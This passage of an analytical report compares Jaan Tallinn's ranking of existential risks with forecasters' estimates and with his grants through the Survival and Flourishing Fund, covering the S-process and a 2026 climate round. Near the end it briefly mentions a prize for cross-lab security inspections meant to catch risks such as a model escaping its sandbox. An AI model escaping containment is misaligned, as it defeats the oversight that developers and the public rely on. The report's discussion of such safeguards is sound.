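| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 33% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No figure | No figure | 5% |

The Metaculus column adds up to more than 100% because each figure comes from a separate question. Its figure for climate change also covers attempts to engineer the climate.

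AI comes first in every column, which supports the top of Tallinn's list. There is less agreement about second place. The tournament's specialists put engineered pathogens second, as Tallinn does, but its superforecasters put nuclear war second. Mandel mistakenly attributes the superforecasters' ranking to all the tournament's forecasters. Climate change comes last on Metaculus and ties for last in Ord's estimates.

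The sizes of the gaps vary much more. Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war, while both groups in the tournament put it at only about five times. Ord and the specialists both put AI at about three times the risk of engineered pandemics, which fits Tallinn's 2018 remark about "a very close race" better than his later "much higher than any other risk". The superforecasters put AI at 38 times the pandemic risk. Nobody in the table comes near Tallinn's offhand "80% doomed". The AI experts' 3% is less than a third of Ord's figure, although Ord's covers a broader class of outcomes over a longer period.

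The superforecasters ranked AI first as a risk of extinction, but their order changed for smaller catastrophes. When the tournament asked about catastrophes that would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, they put nuclear war first, with a median of 4%, compared with about 2% for AI. Tallinn draws a similar distinction between threats to hundreds of millions of people and threats to everyone.

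All the tournament's estimates predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On Metaculus, the share of blame that forecasters gave to AI stayed between 20% and 30% for the three years to September 2022. Mandel found that it then rose to between 30% and 50%, while the figure for nuclear war changed much less, despite the war in Ukraine.

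## How the ranking compares with his giving

Most of Tallinn's grants go to work on AI, as his ranking would suggest, but his giving has not always matched how he ranks the other risks. In 2021 he put synthetic biology second and left nuclear war out of his top three. That year his main grant programme gave more than $1 million to a group that prepares for nuclear winter, and nothing to any group devoted mainly to pandemics.

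### His organisations and his money

Tallinn has supported work on existential risk partly by co-founding two institutions, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Both cover several risks. For example, Kemp was at the Cambridge centre when he wrote about extreme climate change, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned on nuclear weapons as well as AI.

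Tallinn's personal giving has grown a lot since he gave his ranking in 2021. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* publicly committed him to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least the value of 20,000 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) at that year's lowest price. In 2021 the minimum was $14.4 million, and Tallinn (2022) reported giving $22 million. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so the minimum was $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports that he gave $51 million and spent another $2 million on administration and software. The minimum nearly tripled because the price of ether rose, so the increase is not evidence of a change in his view of the risks. His early stake in Anthropic is another source of his wealth.

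Tallinn has continued to give since his pledge ended. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for spending the rest of his money before AI made money irrelevant, Tallinn (2025) replied that he had none. Although he thinks the next dollar does the most good in AI, he wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on".

Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects and evaluates applications while donors make the grants. Its tables list about $39 million of grants from Tallinn for 2024, roughly three-quarters of what he reported giving that year.

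Tallinn publishes a list of priorities to guide the people who evaluate applications. The list has included proposals for regulating AI, such as liability laws and labelling requirements. The evaluators can support other work, and SFF says they sometimes do.

### How the S-process works

SFF decides most grants by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the evaluators and the funder contribute, and the fund's 2026 call for applications explains how organisations enter. The steps are:

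1. An organisation applies, and a "speculator", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen, decides whether to give it an early grant. Applicants without one rarely reach the evaluators.
2. Each evaluator states how much good the next dollar to each applicant would do, and how that value changes as the applicant receives more. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their figures.
3. Tallinn states in a similar way how much he values letting each evaluator direct more of his money.
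4. Software uses both sets of figures to simulate many ways of delegating the budget, and recommends grants.
5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

The method favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about. Suppose one of twelve evaluators would give a vaccine project $500,000 and the others nothing. An equal average of their views would be about $42,000, but the S-process could recommend far more if Tallinn trusted that one evaluator. Something similar happened in 2025 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Of the $1,607,000 recommended for it, $1,561,000 came from the three evaluators in SFF's Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the six in the Main Track.

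Grants for biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks, depended just as heavily on a few people. Three recipients in the 2025 round work mainly in this field. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $1.5 million, SecureBio got $754,000 and Panoplia Laboratories got $60,000. The six Main Track evaluators recommended 94% of that money. Four of them have made their names public, including Nathan Labenz, who asked Tallinn about other existential risks on stage in 2018. None of the four was among the three Main Track evaluators named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A change in biosecurity funding between the two years could therefore reflect a change of evaluators rather than a change in Tallinn's opinion.

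Tallinn still has a good deal of control, because he decides how far to trust each evaluator and can make grants that the process did not recommend. In the second half of 2023, for example, he made what the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls a "unilateral grant" to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A pattern that lasts through several rounds is therefore better evidence of his priorities than any single grant.

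### Grants by risk

SFF does not sort its grants by risk, so any count by risk depends on how each organisation is classified. A simple rule is to count an organisation under AI or biosecurity only if that is its main work, and to leave out those that cover several risks.

By this rule, AI organisations received about $11.8 million of the $19.86 million in SFF's main 2024 round. SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint Biosecurity received $460,000 between them, so AI got about 26 times as much as biosecurity. That ratio is uncertain because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on both subjects, got $1.08 million. If all of that counted as biosecurity, the ratio would fall to about eight.

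The Effective Altruism Forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives a more careful count for 2025. It examined the websites of 89 recipients and assigned each to one or two causes. For each cause, it took the midpoint between a minimum, which counted only organisations that clearly specialised in that cause, and a maximum, which counted every organisation doing some work on it. AI came to $29.4 million, or 86% of the total, and biosecurity to $2.6 million, or about 7%. AI funding was therefore about 11 times biosecurity funding, and the post's minimum and maximum figures give a range of 10 to 14 times. These figures are recommendations, and some of the money may never be paid. About $9.7 million of the round's $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere.

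In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder, and the main round grew to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate. If SFF's table lists the two amounts in the same order as the donors' names, Tallinn's share was about $34 million. Only $61,000 of it was for SecureBio and SecureDNA, while at least $10 million was for groups with AI or alignment in their name or stated purpose. That comparison is misleading on its own because Moskovitz gave the two biosecurity groups $1.56 million, and donors who share a round have less reason to pay for what the other will cover.

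His giving on nuclear war is harder to trace because SFF's list of grants since 2019 includes no group devoted mainly to preventing it. The closest is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if something like a nuclear winter ruins harvests. The table compares SFF's grants to ALLFED with its grants to groups that work mainly on pandemics. The pandemic figures are minimums, since some recipients with general names may also work on pathogens.

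| Year | Pandemic groups | ALLFED | Total for the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | $1.15 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $0.51 million | $0.43 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $1.47 million | $1.16 million | $32.7 million |
| 2024, main round | $0.46 million | $0.11 million | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | $2.31 million | $0.03 million | $34.3 million |
| 2026 main round, Tallinn only | $0.06 million | $0.11 million | $34.1 million |
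| 2026 main round, both funders | $1.62 million | $0.67 million | $63.1 million |

The totals up to 2023 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and include small amounts from other donors. The 2023 total leaves out $9.62 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised.

ALLFED's funding fits Tallinn's views better than it first appears, because he expects some people to survive a nuclear winter, and food would help them rebuild. But from the start of 2021 to mid-2023, SFF gave ALLFED about five times as much as it gave pandemic groups, which is hard to reconcile with ranking synthetic biology second and nuclear war lower. The order then reversed, as ALLFED's grants fell from $1.16 million in 2023 to $30,000 in 2025 while SecureDNA and SecureBio became two of the larger recipients. The Effective Altruism Forum post also reports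 an impression that SFF used to spread its money over more causes, including nuclear risk, and that advances in AI explain the shift.

No grant on the list mentions climate change in its purpose or the recipient's name. The closest are three grants totaling $154,000 to Earth Law Center, an environmental law group, between 2019 and 2023. Two other recipients, Viento and GreenEarth, have names that suggest environmental work, but SFF describes both grants only as general support.

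### Why AI gets so much more

Ord's estimates make AI about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. The grants favored AI by much more, 26 to 1 in 2024 and 11 to 1 in 2025. But a donor who agreed with Ord would care about how much each field receives from everyone, so he would have no reason to divide his own money three to one.

Suppose each doubling of a field's funding removes the same fraction of its original risk. The best split of all donors' money between AI and pandemics is then three to one, the same as the ratio of the risks. If other donors give $10 million to each field and Tallinn has $30 million, the total is $50 million, and the best split is $37.5 million for AI and $12.5 million for pandemics. Tallinn would therefore give $27.5 million to AI and $2.5 million to pandemics, a ratio of 11 to one. The match with 2025 is a coincidence, since other donors do not give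 the two fields equal amounts, but the example shows that a modest difference in risk can lead to very lopsided grants.

The leverage argument explains much less. In the worked example based on Ord's figures, removing AI risk improves humanity's chances 3.2 times as much as removing pandemic risk. If safe AI also halved the other risks, the ratio would rise only to 3.8.

Urgency might explain why AI's share has grown as Tallinn's timeline has shortened. The fall in ALLFED's grants fits this explanation, but the biosecurity grants do not. SecureDNA and SecureBio received almost six times as much in 2025 as in 2024, while the main round grew by less than three-quarters. Someone who cared only about AI arriving within a few years would have had little reason to agree to that increase. But Tallinn's 2021 remarks suggest that he thought engineered pandemics were just as pressing, which would have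 given him a reason.

The pool of applicants also affects where the money goes. An AI group has good reason to apply to a fund known for supporting AI work, and a climate group may not bother. Two of the three tracks in SFF's main round are also about AI, one on how it could strengthen freedom and the other on how it could help people with little power. Evaluators in those tracks recommended 46% of the money in 2025. Many earlier recipients had also moved into AI, so the 2025 count was based only on each group's last two years of work.

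A shortage of good applicants is probably not the whole explanation. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was "getting ridiculously contested". SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also recommended more grants than he had funded, in the hope that other donors would pay for them.

The grants made by SFF's Initiative Committee are a better test, because the committee doesn't wait for applications. In 2024 it granted about $16.6 million of Tallinn's money. None went to a group devoted mainly to pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The largest grant, $4 million, went to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a project called Safe AI for Humanity. If a lack of applicants had been the main reason for AI's large share, the committee could have looked for projects on the other risks.

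Personal connections may also have influenced his giving. Asked why a European gives so much in the United States, Tallinn said it was "about options" and partly due to how he had started. When he became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew about it lived around San Francisco, with a few in Oxford, and he found his collaborators there. He was explaining where he gives rather than which causes he chooses, but those collaborators worked on AI. He was also on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (2023). The center and its campaigning arm received about $5.1 million through SFF in 2024, about 11 times the total for all the biosecurity groups.

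Other donors' spending would be a good reason to give less to climate change. Governments and companies spend far more on clean energy than anyone spends on AI safety, which fits Tallinn's argument on Edge about marginal impact. Other donors' spending is a much weaker reason for leaving out nuclear war, where the loss of one foundation cut funding sharply. On neglectedness alone, work to prevent nuclear war should have become more attractive to him, but SFF's list shows no shift toward it.

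Tallinn's recent grants reflect his growing hope in public pressure as a way to deal with AI. In SFF's 2026 main round, PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, received $1.02 million from him and $480,000 from Moskovitz. It had never appeared on SFF's list before.

### The 2026 climate round

In 2026 SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and reserved part of it for three "theme rounds", on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Tallinn was to give each round $2 million to $4 million. The climate round was open to work on clean energy, carbon capture, farming, ecosystems and policy, with a particular interest in uses of AI, and had its own evaluators with relevant expertise. No theme round covered nuclear war or pandemics, although groups working on them could apply to the main round.

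The money is small beside global climate spending, but it could matter in a narrow field. Climate Change AI (2026), a non-profit that supports the use of AI against climate change, awarded $1.7 million to 12 projects in April, chosen from more than 400 submissions. With that much interest, a lack of potential applicants probably didn't keep climate work out of SFF's earlier rounds.

In its call for applications, SFF said it wanted to fund more kinds of organisation and "expand our philanthropic cause areas", with themes that might not have found support before. It justified the climate theme by citing damage to wildlife and farming, and the ways AI could either speed up clean energy or increase demand for power, without mentioning human extinction. SFF raised extinction under the human enhancement theme, but the danger it described was that AI could replace humanity.

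This makes the climate round look like an attempt to diversify Tallinn's giving, and there is no sign that he has moved climate change up his ranking. The round's minimum of $2 million would be more than 30 times what he gave SecureBio and SecureDNA in the 2026 main round. If his grants directly reflected his priorities, he would now consider climate change far more dangerous than engineered pandemics, but he has not said that.

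A prize announced the same year better shows what he considers urgent. SFF's sister company is offering $5 million to $20 million to start a system in which leading AI developers, under independent supervision, inspect one another's security before releasing new models. The inspections would look for risks such as a model escaping from its sandbox. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, more than the maximum for the whole climate round.

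SFF expected to announce the theme-round grants by the end of November 2026, and its list had none as of mid-November. The money is due by the end of March 2027, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.
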